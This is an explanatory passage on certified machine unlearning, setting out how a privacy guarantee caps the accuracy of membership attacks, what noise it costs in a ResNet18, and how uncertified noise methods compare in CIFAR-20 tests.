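Certified unlearning limits how far the distribution of unlearned models can differ from that of retrained ones. If the guarantee covers the released weights, the same limit applies to anything an attacker calculates from them, including slopes, curvatures and the number of steps needed to relearn an example. It therefore also holds for attacks that have not been invented yet.

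For an attacker who has to decide whether a model unlearned an example or never saw it, the definition gives

$$\text{true positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false positive rate}+\delta .$$

With $\delta=0$, the highest possible balanced accuracy is $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest balanced accuracy | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
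|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 3 gives almost no protection as measured by average attack accuracy, but it still prevents an attacker from confidently identifying more than a few people. The 52.5% in the first row is a certified limit that no attack can exceed. It happens to equal the highest attack accuracy measured for Orthogonal Unlearning and Replay on CIFAR-20 classes, which a better attack might well exceed.

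The usual price is noise. If a method can prove that its weights are within a distance $\Delta$ of the retrained model's, it can obtain the guarantee (for $\varepsilon$ below 1) by adding normally distributed noise to every weight with standard deviation

$$\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\Delta=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the noise is about 0.1 per weight. In a ResNet18 with 11 million weights, it moves the model a distance of about 320 to hide an error of at most 0.01. Further training on the retained data can repair some of the damage without weakening the guarantee, because this training doesn't use the forgotten data.

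Proving a small $\Delta$ is harder, because two training runs of a deep network can end far apart even on the same data. Proofs for deep networks therefore need strong assumptions or produce values of $\varepsilon$ too large to be useful. A method with such a proof may still leak little, as one did in the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, but its certificate doesn't show this.

Adding noise without a proof offers no such assurance. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-20 tests, the Fisher-noise method had test accuracy nine points lower than retraining and still leaked the most information about individual images. Differential privacy during the original training comes with a proof, but Xue and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy even more.

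Even a strong certificate doesn't protect against an attacker who compares the unlearned model with a copy of the old one.
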